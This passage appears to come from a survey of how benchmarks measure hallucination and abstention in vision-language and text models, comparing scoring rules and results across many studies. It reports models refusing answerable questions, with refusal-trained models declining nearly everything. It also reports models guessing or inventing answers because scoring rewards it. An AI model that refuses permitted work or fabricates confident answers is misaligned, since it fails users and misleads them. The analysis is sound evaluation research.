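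VisualSimpleQA pairs each image question with a text version that names what the image shows, so it can be used to compare how often a model declines with and without having to recognise something. GPT-4o declined none of the text questions and 3.0 per cent of the image questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 7.6 to 12.6 per cent. But Llama 3.2 11B declined less often with images (13.8 per cent, down from 26.0), and its wrong answers rose from 24.0 to 45.4 per cent. QVQ-72B-Preview had an even larger drop, from declining 44.8 per cent of the text questions to 0.2 per cent of the image questions. How often a model declines text questions therefore does not reliably predict how often it declines image questions.

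Wang and colleagues made a separate test of the 129 hardest questions. With images, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered 37.2 per cent of these correctly. GPT-4o got 55.0 per cent wrong and declined 7.8 per cent, while Claude got 38.0 per cent wrong and declined 24.8 per cent. The two models would tie on an ordinary accuracy score, although GPT-4o gave wrong answers about one and a half times as often.

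### One set of results, several rates

Suppose a model gets *c* = 50 of 100 questions right, gets *i* = 20 wrong and declines *n* = 30. Researchers can summarise these results in several ways.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*) | 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | 71.4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | *i* / (*c* + *i* + *n*) | 20% |
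| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | *i* / (*c* + *i*) | 28.6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | *i* / (*i* + *n*) | 40% |
| F-score | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*) | 0.59 |
| Penalty score, with *p* points off for an error | (*c* − *pi*) / (*c* + *i* + *n*) | 0.30 if *p* = 1 |

The same 20 wrong answers give a rate of 20, 28.6 or 40 per cent, and a researcher could reasonably call any of these the hallucination rate. The last is useful for studying what a model does when it lacks the answer, because it excludes the questions the model got right. But it can mislead, since a model that answers 98 questions correctly and the other two wrongly has a rate of 100 per cent by this measure.

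SimpleQA summarizes performance in a single number, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. This kind of average stays low if either of them is low. In the example, the F-score is 100 / (100 + 40 + 30), or about 0.59.

SimpleQA's F-score doesn't penalise wrong answers much. In the original results, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had almost the same F-score, 0.082 and 0.086. But Haiku answered 5.1 per cent of the questions correctly and 19.6 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest, while GPT-4o mini answered 8.6 per cent correctly and 90.5 per cent wrongly.

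The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues warn that a guess always raises the expected score if it has a better than even chance of being right, but guesses with a lower chance can raise it too. When a model attempts a question that it would otherwise have declined, the denominator grows by 1, and the numerator grows by 2 if the answer is right. The expected score therefore rises whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For the model in the example, any guess with more than a 29 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score.

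The penalty score removes the loophole, but it requires choosing a value for *p*. The example scores 0.30 with *p* = 1 and −1.30 with *p* = 9. At *p* = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90 per cent of its attempts are correct, and no model in the original study reached that level.

### The argument that tests teach models to guess

OpenAI argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. A guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average and declining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average unless *q* is zero, when the two tie.

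OpenAI checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Most of the cultural knowledge tests described earlier also encourage models to guess rather than decline.

The proposed remedy is to take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, where *t* is the confidence that a model should have before it answers. The expected score for answering is then

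*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. If *t* = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and zero from declining, so it should decline. At 80 per cent confidence it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. The paper itself prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but this must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile from about 67 per cent.

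Other tests, including some school examinations, have long taken off points for errors. OpenAI adds that the instructions should state the threshold, and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt the scheme instead of leaving it to specialised tests of hallucination. Researchers could then ask the same questions at several thresholds to check whether a model declines more as the penalty rises and whether its remaining answers are accurate enough. OpenAI calls this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number.

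### Objections

Claude 3 Haiku declined 75 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, while GPT-4o mini declined less than 1 per cent. The scoring of popular tests does not explain this difference by itself, because the companies compete on many of the same tests, so the developers' training choices must matter a great deal.

A defender could reply that the incentive to guess is real even if some companies resist it, and that resisting it lowers a model's score. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right more often than GPT-4o when it attempted an answer (44.5 per cent against 38.0), but GPT-4o had the higher overall accuracy (38.2 per cent against 28.9) because it attempted nearly everything. This reply seems right, but the mathematics establishes only which behaviour scores best. Showing that these scores caused the guessing would take an experiment, such as training otherwise identical models with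 different penalties.

Another objection is that no single penalty suits every use. Misnaming a coffee pot does little harm, but wrongly claiming that a dish contains no nuts could be dangerous. OpenAI accepts that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm but considers setting it that way impractical. It argues that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the model is told what it is, just as students can accept negative marking they know about in advance. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, agrees that knowledge tests should penalise wrong answers but sees a place for unpenalised attempts in work such as coding, where trying something that may fail can be useful.

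OpenAI argues that letting models look things up won't fully solve the problem, because a search doesn't always produce a confident answer, and when it doesn't, right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess.

The most important objection for cultural questions is that three grades are too few. "A traditional Ethiopian coffee pot" is neither a full answer nor an admission of ignorance, and a confident error differs from a tentative one. OpenAI concedes this, calling the three categories a "false trichotomy", and defends them as better than two. That is a fair defence of replacing right-or-wrong scoring, but it doesn't settle how to score a vague but true answer. The decision would matter more if errors were penalised, because the model would then lose points if its answer were graded incorrect.

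### Missing and misleading evidence

Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models decline when they lack the evidence for an answer. They call declining "deflection" and their test VLM-DeflectionBench. It has 2,775 items from six earlier collections, most of them questions about an image. The researchers asked each question in four scenarios:

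- With no evidence, the model gets the question and any image that belongs to it, and has to rely on what it learned in training.
- With correct evidence, it also gets texts or pictures that contain the answer.
- With mixed evidence, it gets the correct evidence along with distractors, which are similar texts or pictures that don't contain the answer.
- With distractors only, it gets no useful evidence and should nearly always decline.

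The prompt included an instruction to answer only when confident. GPT-4o graded the responses by SimpleQA's rules. The table shows the percentages of correct, declined and wrong responses, in that order, for five of the models.

| Model | No evidence | Correct evidence | Mixed evidence | Distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 / 2 / 75 | 73 / 14 / 13 | 60 / 15 / 26 | 4 / 61 / 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 / 8 / 66 | 60 / 26 / 14 | 51 / 29 / 21 | 2 / 76 / 22 |
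| Claude Opus 4 | 7 / 65 / 28 | 49 / 42 / 9 | 32 / 59 / 9 | 1 / 88 / 11 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3 / 71 / 27 | 43 / 47 / 10 | 24 / 62 / 15 | 1 / 84 / 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3 / 5 / 92 | 61 / 5 / 34 | 45 / 5 / 50 | 2 / 14 / 84 |

No model did well in every condition. Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Small 3.1 were the best at declining when given only distractors, but they declined more than 40 per cent of the questions when given the correct evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-32B almost never declined, and got half the questions wrong when the evidence was mixed.

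The no-evidence scenario is the closest to an ordinary user's question about a photograph. When GPT-5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98 per cent of the time and declined 2 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4 gave a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and declined 70 per cent of the time. The questions were unusually hard, because Moratelli and colleagues kept only those that four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B, all answered wrongly without evidence. This also excluded any question that one of the four models declined, which inflates those models' error rates.

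Adding distractors raised GPT-5's rate of declining from 2 to 61 per cent, which is surprising because these irrelevant documents contain no information about the answer. Its correct answers fell from 24 to 4 per cent, so it must have withheld or changed many answers that it would otherwise have got right. Perhaps missing information is easier to detect in a document about the wrong subject than in the model's own knowledge. The system prompt may also have contributed, since it presented the task as answering from retrieved material.

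The type of distractor also affected how often the model declined. When the correct evidence was a picture and the distractors were also pictures, the small model Keye-1.5-8B got 71 per cent wrong and declined 19 per cent. When the distractors were texts, it got 16 per cent wrong and declined 83 per cent. The main effect of the text distractors was therefore to replace wrong answers with abstentions. They also stopped the model from using the picture, since accuracy fell from 9 to 1 per cent, and Moratelli and colleagues conclude that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence.

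More distractors made models answer wrongly more often but decline only slightly more often. As the number of distractors alongside the correct evidence rose from one to ten, Mistral Small 3.1's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 18.3 per cent, while its rate of declining rose from 52.0 to 55.9 per cent.

One person checked 400 of GPT-4o's grades, drawn equally from the four scenarios, and agreed with 92.6 per cent of them. Unlike the audits of automated graders described earlier, this one included questions that the model should have answered. The paper reports an average kappa of .91, which cannot be quite right, because 92.6 per cent agreement on three grades allows a kappa of at most about .89, though that is still high.

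### Scoring image answers against a list of facts

FACTS Multimodal, a Google test of about 1,500 questions about images, instead checks each response against a list of facts. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, had people list the facts relevant to each question and mark some as essential. An automated grader then checks each response for Coverage, meaning that it includes the essential facts, and No-Contradiction, meaning that nothing in it conflicts with the list, the image or common knowledge. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

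This rule is strict for long answers. One model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 46.9 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 44.1 per cent.

The published scores do not include a separate count of abstentions. "I don't know" should fail Coverage and pass No-Contradiction, as should an answer that is true but incomplete. GPT-5 passed No-Contradiction on 64.7 per cent of the questions and passed both on 44.1 per cent, so 20.6 per cent of its responses passed No-Contradiction but failed Coverage. If its abstentions contained no false statements, they are all in that group, and it declined at most 20.6 per cent of the questions. The same subtraction gives upper limits of 11.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.3 per cent for Grok 4. GPT-5 may have declined more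 often than the others, or it may have written shorter answers.

These limits are approximate because the grader makes mistakes. When it reported a contradiction, human annotators agreed only 63 per cent of the time.

FACTS Parametric, the text-only part of the same leaderboard, does count abstentions, as a "hedging rate". GPT-5 mini declined 67.6 per cent of the questions, answered 16.0 per cent correctly and got about 16 per cent wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini declined 10.5 per cent, answered 20.4 per cent correctly and got about 69 per cent wrong. The leaderboard uses accuracy in its overall score, so o4-mini gets more credit than GPT-5 mini for this part, despite giving about four times as many wrong answers.

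### The leading models in autumn 2026

The most recent figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis. Its questions are text-only, so it shows what models do when they lack a fact, but not when they fail to recognise what a picture shows. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. In the worked example, this rate is 40 per cent.

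By this measure, the leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they can't give the right answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it had reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

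A model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly everything, so a low rate doesn't mean that it knows much. Before Artificial Analysis added the Gemini 4 models to its results page, the lowest rate listed there was 1 per cent, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B.

A model that knows many of the answers can get a high overall score even if it often guesses when it doesn't know. The main AA-Omniscience index runs from −100 to 100. Declining carries no penalty, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers give a score of zero, so the index is equivalent to the penalty score with *p* = 1, multiplied by 100. On the same results page, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67 per cent and an index of 43, one point below the leader. These figures imply that it answered about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of around 73 per cent of the questions it didn't get right.

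Scores on the index have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By autumn 2026 the leader, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 44.

Rates that companies publish for their own models may look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it published for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2 to 2 per cent on launch day. OpenAI said it had corrected its figures to reflect the performance of the available model. Neither figure can be compared with an AA-Omniscience rate unless the questions and the denominator are the same.

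Artificial Analysis has also partly done what OpenAI proposed, by rewarding restraint in a mainstream ranking. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the weights in version 5.0 of the firm's general index as 10 per cent for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent for its non-hallucination rate, which is 100 per cent minus the hallucination rate. For the model in the worked example, one more correct guess would add about 0.06 points to the general index and one more wrong guess would subtract 0.10. Guessing would therefore raise its expected score only if the chance of being right exceeded about 63 per cent. This threshold changes with the model's other results and cannot be inferred from the question, so the index still falls short of stating a confidence target.

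### Telling a model to guess or to hold back

How often a model declines also depends on what the prompt asks for. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the research organisation tests models on a 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA, again without images. When Epoch AI asked the questions with no added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. In August 2026 it began adding an instruction that opens with "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. For the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent.

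The instruction makes sense for Epoch AI, which wants to measure how much models know and reports only the share of correct answers. A model that declined a question it could have answered would seem to know less than it does. The instruction also fits OpenAI's scheme, in which a threshold of zero means the model should always make its best guess. But the change shows that a figure such as 82 per cent describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 responds when it has no instruction about guessing, and is not a fixed property of the model.

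Instructions to abstain have just as strong an effect, as Moratelli and colleagues found with vision-language models. In the no-evidence scenario, Claude Opus 4 declined 33 per cent of the questions when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, 65 per cent when it was instructed to answer only if confident, and 98 per cent when it was instructed to refuse if it had any doubt. A researcher could report any of these figures as the model's abstention rate.

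The strictest prompt also made models decline questions that they could answer. With correct evidence and no instruction about abstaining, Mistral Small 3.1 got 66.2 per cent right and 19.7 per cent wrong, and declined 14.1 per cent. With the strictest prompt, it got 13.3 per cent right and 0.9 per cent wrong, and declined 85.8 per cent. About 74 per cent of the additional abstentions replaced correct answers, close to the 77 per cent of its original attempts that were correct, so the prompt removed right and wrong answers in nearly the same proportions as the model had given them. Of the few answers that remained, 94 per cent were correct, so the model did keep some of its more reliable answers, but it lost most of its correct ones.

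This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's proposal, which also relies on models adjusting their behaviour to an instruction. However, the prompts in this experiment did not define "any doubt" with a numerical threshold or state a penalty. A prompt that does both might produce better results.

Asking the same questions with both a cautious prompt and one that tells the model to guess would make abstentions much more informative. If a model declines a question under the cautious prompt but guesses correctly under the other, it probably had the answer and didn't need to abstain. If its guess is wrong, declining was the better response.

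## Experiments in which the question cannot be answered

Another way to study declining is to ask questions that cannot be answered. Researchers remove the picture, degrade it, or ask about something that it doesn't show or that doesn't exist. Declining is then correct and any specific answer is made up, so a rater needs little knowledge of the subject to code the response. *Tone Matters* uses this method with illegible name badges, and AbstentionBench uses it with text questions. The results depend heavily on what is missing and how the question is phrased.

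### Real photographs and questions they can't settle

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, put 12,158 questions about 2,334 images to 28 models. The questions are of four types, which a photograph of elephants near water can illustrate:

- A context-dependent question needs information from outside the picture, such as why the elephants are gathering there.
- A false-premise question contradicts the picture, for example by asking how the elephants keep warm in a blizzard when there is no snow.
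- A subjective question asks for an opinion, such as whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings.
- A vague question doesn't pick anything out, as in "What is the color of the thing behind them?"

A grader based on OpenAI's o3-mini, without access to the image, classified each response as a refusal or not. Refusals included direct statements such as "I can't answer this" and indirect replies such as "This is a complex question" with no definite answer. GPT-4o then gave scores from 1 to 10 for the reasons given in each refusal and for the helpfulness of every response. People agreed with the automated grading 91 per cent of the time.

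On average, the models refused 21.3 per cent of the questions. QVQ-72B refused the fewest (7.4 per cent) and Llama 3.2 90B the most (55.3 per cent), but Llama also scored lowest for the reasons it gave and for helpfulness.

The average is low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Four models wrote nearly 800,000 of them, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. During this selection, the five models therefore refused, on average, at most 40 per cent of the questions that were kept. All five were also among the 28 models later tested. The 21.3 per cent figure applies to questions picked because models tend to answer them, and models probably decline ordinary unanswerable questions more often.

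Refusal rates varied widely with the type of question. In a sample of 1,000 questions, five models refused an average of 67 per cent of the false-premise questions, 30 per cent of the context-dependent ones, 12 per cent of the vague ones and 3.5 per cent of the subjective ones. The 3.5 per cent figure is doubtful because one of the five models, Llama 3.2 90B, refused more than 30 per cent of subjective questions according to the paper, which alone would bring the average above 6 per cent.

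It is also debatable whether a model should refuse all of these questions. Someone who is asked whether a photograph evokes the interconnectedness of life can reasonably say yes. Another question is whether a shop's customers are mostly locals or tourists. One model answered "locals" after noting that there was no American flag or English signage and saying that locals were "more likely". Zhu and colleagues call this dishonest, although the model gave its evidence and indicated that it was uncertain.

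The definition of a context-dependent question includes questions that need background knowledge, so it has the same flaw as the prompt in *Dr. No*. Taken literally, it would credit a model for refusing to name a jebena it recognised.

### When the picture gets worse

Zhu and colleagues also damaged the images in that sample by adding two kinds of random noise and, separately, by cutting the contrast to a fifth of its original level. Both kinds of noise lowered the refusal rate in all five models, by between 1.4 and 8.4 percentage points, though one might expect models to decline more often when images are less clear. Low contrast had mixed effects, from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 4.2.

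Zhu and colleagues suggest that a noisy image still contains recognisable patterns, which give the model a false impression that it understands the picture. Another explanation is that noise hides evidence that the question is faulty. These questions were unanswerable even before noise was added. To reject a question about elephants in a blizzard, for example, a model has to detect that there is no snow, which is harder in a noisy image. The models may therefore have lost some of this evidence without becoming more confident. Separate results for each type of question under noise would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports them only for changes in image contrast.

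Training on examples of good refusals raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on a set of test questions from 29 to 99 per cent. The score for the reasons it gave fell from 7.0 to 3.1, close to the range reserved for refusals that give no reason. In a related experiment with a different training method, the same model reached a refusal rate of 99.9 per cent, while its score on MMMU, a general test of image understanding, fell from 51 to 17 per cent. A model could produce results like these by refusing nearly every question, without having learned which ones are unanswerable.

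### Impossible objects

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 images of things that can't exist: surreal scenes, animals fused with objects, and fictional or mythological figures. Each image has five questions, such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running or how Zeus generates electricity. Four models answered each question twice, once with four wrong options and once with no options. Both prompts included an instruction to return the number 5 if the answer was uncertain. The table shows how often each model returned 5, in per cent.

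| Model | Fictional figures, options | Fused animals, options | Surreal scenes, options | Fictional figures, no options | Fused animals, no options | Surreal scenes, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | 74 | 48 | 89 | 93 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 34 | 26 | 79 | 81 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 29 | 29 | 61 | 70 | 47 |
| LLaVA 7B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 95 | 97 | 98 |

Every model declined more often when there were no options. Saadat and colleagues conclude that options lead models to answer, which is plausible, but a flaw in the prompt may exaggerate the effect. Without options, the prompt still included the instruction to "just write the option number", and the only number it gave was 5, the code for declining. A model that followed the instruction literally would therefore always be counted as declining.

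LLaVA seems to have declined questions whether or not they could be answered. It abstained on 97 per cent of the unanswerable questions and on the same share of 1,000 ordinary questions that did have answers, again asked without options. A ranking based only on abstention on unanswerable questions would therefore put it first of the four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash would come last in that ranking, having declined 60 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but it declined only 15 per cent of the answerable ones.

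The models also had to justify each answer in one line. When they wrongly chose an option, some of their justifications were objections to the question, such as "The premise of the question is nonsensical". AbstentionBench counts rejecting the premise as abstaining. Here the model still picked an option, so it was scored as failing to decline even though it had noticed the problem.

### No picture at all

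The simplest way to make a question about a picture unanswerable is to leave out the picture, as Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) did in a side test in *OneScene-Bench*. Their main test shows a model two photographs of the same place and asks how many objects of some kind there are, whether the two views are consistent, or which of two objects is nearer to a third. In the side test, they sent four open models the same questions without the photographs, and counted a response as a refusal only if it explicitly said that the question couldn't be answered without them.

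| Model | Counting (700 questions) | Consistency (300) | Nearer object (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 21 | 300 | 293 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemma refused 98 per cent of the questions about distance and 3 per cent of the counting questions. Suhas and colleagues take such differences to show that models vary in whether they recognise that visual information is necessary. That doesn't explain Gemma's results very well, because the photographs were always missing, every prompt referred to "these two images", and Gemma noted their absence in nearly 600 cases. It is very unlikely to have missed the same absence when the question was about chairs.

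The wording of the prompts is a better explanation. The counting prompt ends "Reply with only one integer and no explanation", which rules out a written refusal. The other two prompts also prescribe an exact form of answer, but they don't forbid an explanation, and Gemma ignored the prescribed form to refuse. Counting questions may also encourage guessing because small numbers are often right. Without images, Gemma answered about 26 per cent of the counting questions correctly. Nobody has tested either explanation, though swapping the last lines of the prompts would be enough to do so.

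Any study that examines only wrong answers will miss these lucky guesses. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly chose the nearer object 64 per cent of the time without any photographs. LLaVA-OneVision-2 scored 50 per cent on consistency with or without photographs because it always answered "yes".

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models given no image often describe one that would support their answer, and that these descriptions are not noticeably different from those written with a real image. A rater who reads only the text therefore can't tell whether the model was given an image, even when the response is long. *Mirage Probes* (2026) addresses this by comparing a model's responses to the same question with and without the image.

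Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to decline unanswerable questions. After training, it no longer invented answers when given a blank image, but it still invented some when given a real image of the right kind but not the one the question was about.

### Spoiled pictures with "unknown" as an option

If the prompt offers "unknown" as an answer, a model can decline without breaking the required format. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added this option to a test that asks whether a particular object is in the picture. They removed the image, covered three quarters of it in black, or mixed it with 75 per cent random noise. The table shows, in percentages, how often six of their seven models chose "unknown" and how accurate those models were on the ordinary yes-or-no version of the test, where guessing would score about 50.

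| Model | No image: accuracy | No image: "unknown" | Mostly black: accuracy | Mostly black: "unknown" | Noise: accuracy | Noise: "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 | 0 | 81 | 5 | 60 | 81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57 | 0 | 80 | 9 | 54 | 78 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50 | 11 | 80 | 0 | 71 | 1 |
| Molmo-7B | 51 | 0 | 77 | 2 | 75 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 71 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 72 | 0 |

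Lan and colleagues conclude that most models rarely express uncertainty, even when the evidence is extremely weak. This is too harsh for the blacked-out images, where the models still answered about four in five questions correctly, because the visible quarter of a kitchen is a good guide to whether the picture contains an oven. If the models had chosen "unknown" instead, they would have missed many correct answers.

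The criticism does hold when there is no image. There the models were mostly at chance, and five of the six never chose "unknown".

When the images were noisy, the two models whose accuracy fell closest to chance chose "unknown" about 80 per cent of the time, while those that still scored above 70 per cent rarely did. But the same two models never chose "unknown" when the image was missing, although their chances of answering correctly were about equally poor. They may have learned to decline when an image is noisy, without estimating how likely they are to be right.

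Hiding an object in an image can leave evidence that it is there. When Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object's pixels, models still said it was present in 67 to 94 per cent of cases. The black patch kept the object's outline and the rest of the scene was unchanged, so "yes" was often a reasonable inference. Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a stronger test because the right answer is then "no". Six models still answered "yes" to between 27 and 63 per cent of these questions.

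### When the question has several answers

A question may also have too many answers. If a photograph shows three men and the user asks "What is the man holding?", the model can answer for one man, ask which one the user means, or answer for each. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) studied the last two, which they call clarification and enumeration, in three open models of about eight billion parameters.

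Left to themselves, the models almost never asked for clarification. The researchers tried an explicit instruction, and they also tried steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes. For each layer of the model, they averaged the difference between its activations for responses that handled the ambiguity (*h*⁺) and for responses that simply picked one person or object (*h*⁻):

*v* = mean(*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

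They then added a multiple of this vector, *h*′ = *h* + *αv*, at each step of the response. A positive *α* should make the model more likely to ask or enumerate, and a negative *α* should make it less likely to do so.

Qwen3-VL-8B asked for clarification in 3 per cent of ambiguous cases with steering alone, 44 per cent with the instruction alone and 92 per cent with both. Across the three models and two sets of questions, the combination produced clarification or enumeration in an average of 86 per cent of ambiguous cases, but also in 66 per cent of clear ones, where a direct answer would have been better. Riedler and colleagues therefore added a simple classifier that predicted from Qwen3-VL's activations whether the question was ambiguous, and used its prediction to set the sign of *α*. The rates became 74 per cent for ambiguous questions and 17 per cent for clear ones, and the share of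 all questions handled appropriately rose from 59 to 77 per cent.

The classifier was right on 77 per cent of one set of questions and 94 per cent of the other, so Qwen3-VL's activations contained a good deal of information about ambiguity that its ordinary responses didn't show.

Neither type of response fits easily into the categories of correct, wrong and declined. A request for clarification is an abstention, but a far more useful one than "I don't know". "The man on the left has a phone and the one on the right has a cup" is a complete answer. Both parts of it can be true, so it only superficially resembles "a hanbok or a kimono", where only one option can be right. Listing several possibilities also gives a model more chances to be wrong. When a person checked 50 responses to ambiguous questions from each model, 9 to 16 per model listed several possibilities, as they should, but got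 facts about the picture wrong.

### Things that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) comes closest to testing missing knowledge, but it uses no images. Jung and Gonen invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. Then they asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged not to abstain.

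Across six widely used open models, the rate of treating invented terms as real was 16 per cent for questions about existence and 33 per cent for questions about meaning. It ranged from 7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The gap between types of question could be much wider in a single model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, treated only 4 per cent of invented terms as real when asked if they existed, but it made up an origin for 73 per cent when the question assumed they existed and asked where they came from.

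Jung and Gonen sort abstentions into five types. A model may express uncertainty, suggest that the user meant a similar term, ask for context, guess at the meaning from the parts of the name, or avoid the specific question while assuming that the thing exists. An example of the last type is the reply that an invented term "is not something that was released at a certain point", which gives no date but still treats the term as real. Other abstentions also contained false claims. Among 64 that the researchers read closely, 11 contained incorrect or invented information about related things.

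Some of the invented terms also make sense. "Levamisole dermatitis" isn't in the text collection, but levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor could say what the phrase would mean. The benchmark counts a confident explanation of it as a hallucination.

The finding most relevant to cultural questions is that models abstain on real but rare concepts much as they do on invented ones. Jung and Gonen asked eight models about rare concepts, which appear no more than 15 times in the text collection, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.76 with those for rare concepts and 0.32 with those for common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts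 can stand in for rare ones in studies of how models behave at the edge of their knowledge.

That is reasonable as a statement about average rates. But the comparison counts abstentions without checking whether the answers about rare concepts were true, so a correct explanation of a rare term counts the same as a made-up one. It also doesn't show whether a model abstains on the particular rare terms it would otherwise get wrong. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones, so part of their success came from abstaining more in general.

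### Missing evidence and missing knowledge

These experiments don't directly show what a model will do with a sharp photograph of a jebena when it doesn't know the name, because in that case nothing in the picture or the question indicates that it should decline. The right response depends on two things, which the table separates.

| | The model knows the word "jebena" | The model doesn't know it |
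|---|---|---|
| The pot is in plain view | answer | decline |
| An arm hides the pot | decline or hedge | decline |

Experiments that remove or spoil evidence test whether a model responds differently when the question cannot be answered (the bottom row) than when it can be answered and the model knows the answer (the top left). A test of self-knowledge has to compare the two cells in the top row, where the picture and the question are the same and only the model's knowledge differs.

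In the bottom row, the right response is the same or nearly the same for every model, so something other than the model could choose it. A separate filter like the one Ahmed and colleagues used to reject unsuitable images needs no information about what the model has learned. A model could also learn to do this itself by declining whenever a picture is blank or a premise is false. It would do well on many of these tests but could still misname unfamiliar objects, for example by calling every unfamiliar coffee pot a dallah.

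A model that does poorly with one prompt may still have usable information about its own limits. Gemma answered the counting questions and gpt-oss-20b invented origins, but both models had shown that they could detect the problem when the prompt was worded differently.

These studies give little reason to expect that models which decline when evidence is missing will also tend to decline when knowledge is missing, although this remains possible. Even among questions that all lacked evidence, the same models refused two thirds of one type and an eighth of another, and Gemma went from refusing almost every question to refusing almost none, although the images were missing throughout.

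The results for rare concepts are more encouraging, but text gives a model a clue that a photograph doesn't. A question about "entermolecule chemistry" contains the unfamiliar word, so a model can detect that it is unusual. When a user shows a model a coffee pot and asks what it is called, the prompt doesn't contain the unfamiliar name. The model would have to detect that it has no strong candidate for the name, even though several better-known names for similar pots are available.

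## Whether declining tracks the chance of being wrong

A model that declines 40 per cent of a test may be declining the questions it would get wrong, or declining almost at random. To find out which, researchers have to ask the declined questions again and make the model answer.

### Making the model answer

Suppose researchers ask two models the same 200 cultural questions twice, first with a prompt that allows "I don't know" and then with one that requires a best guess. Each model declines 80 questions under the first prompt and gets 100 right under the second. The table sorts each model's best guesses by whether it had answered or declined the question under the first prompt.

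| | Model A: answered | Model A: declined | Model B: answered | Model B: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess right | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Best guess wrong | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Share right | 67% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

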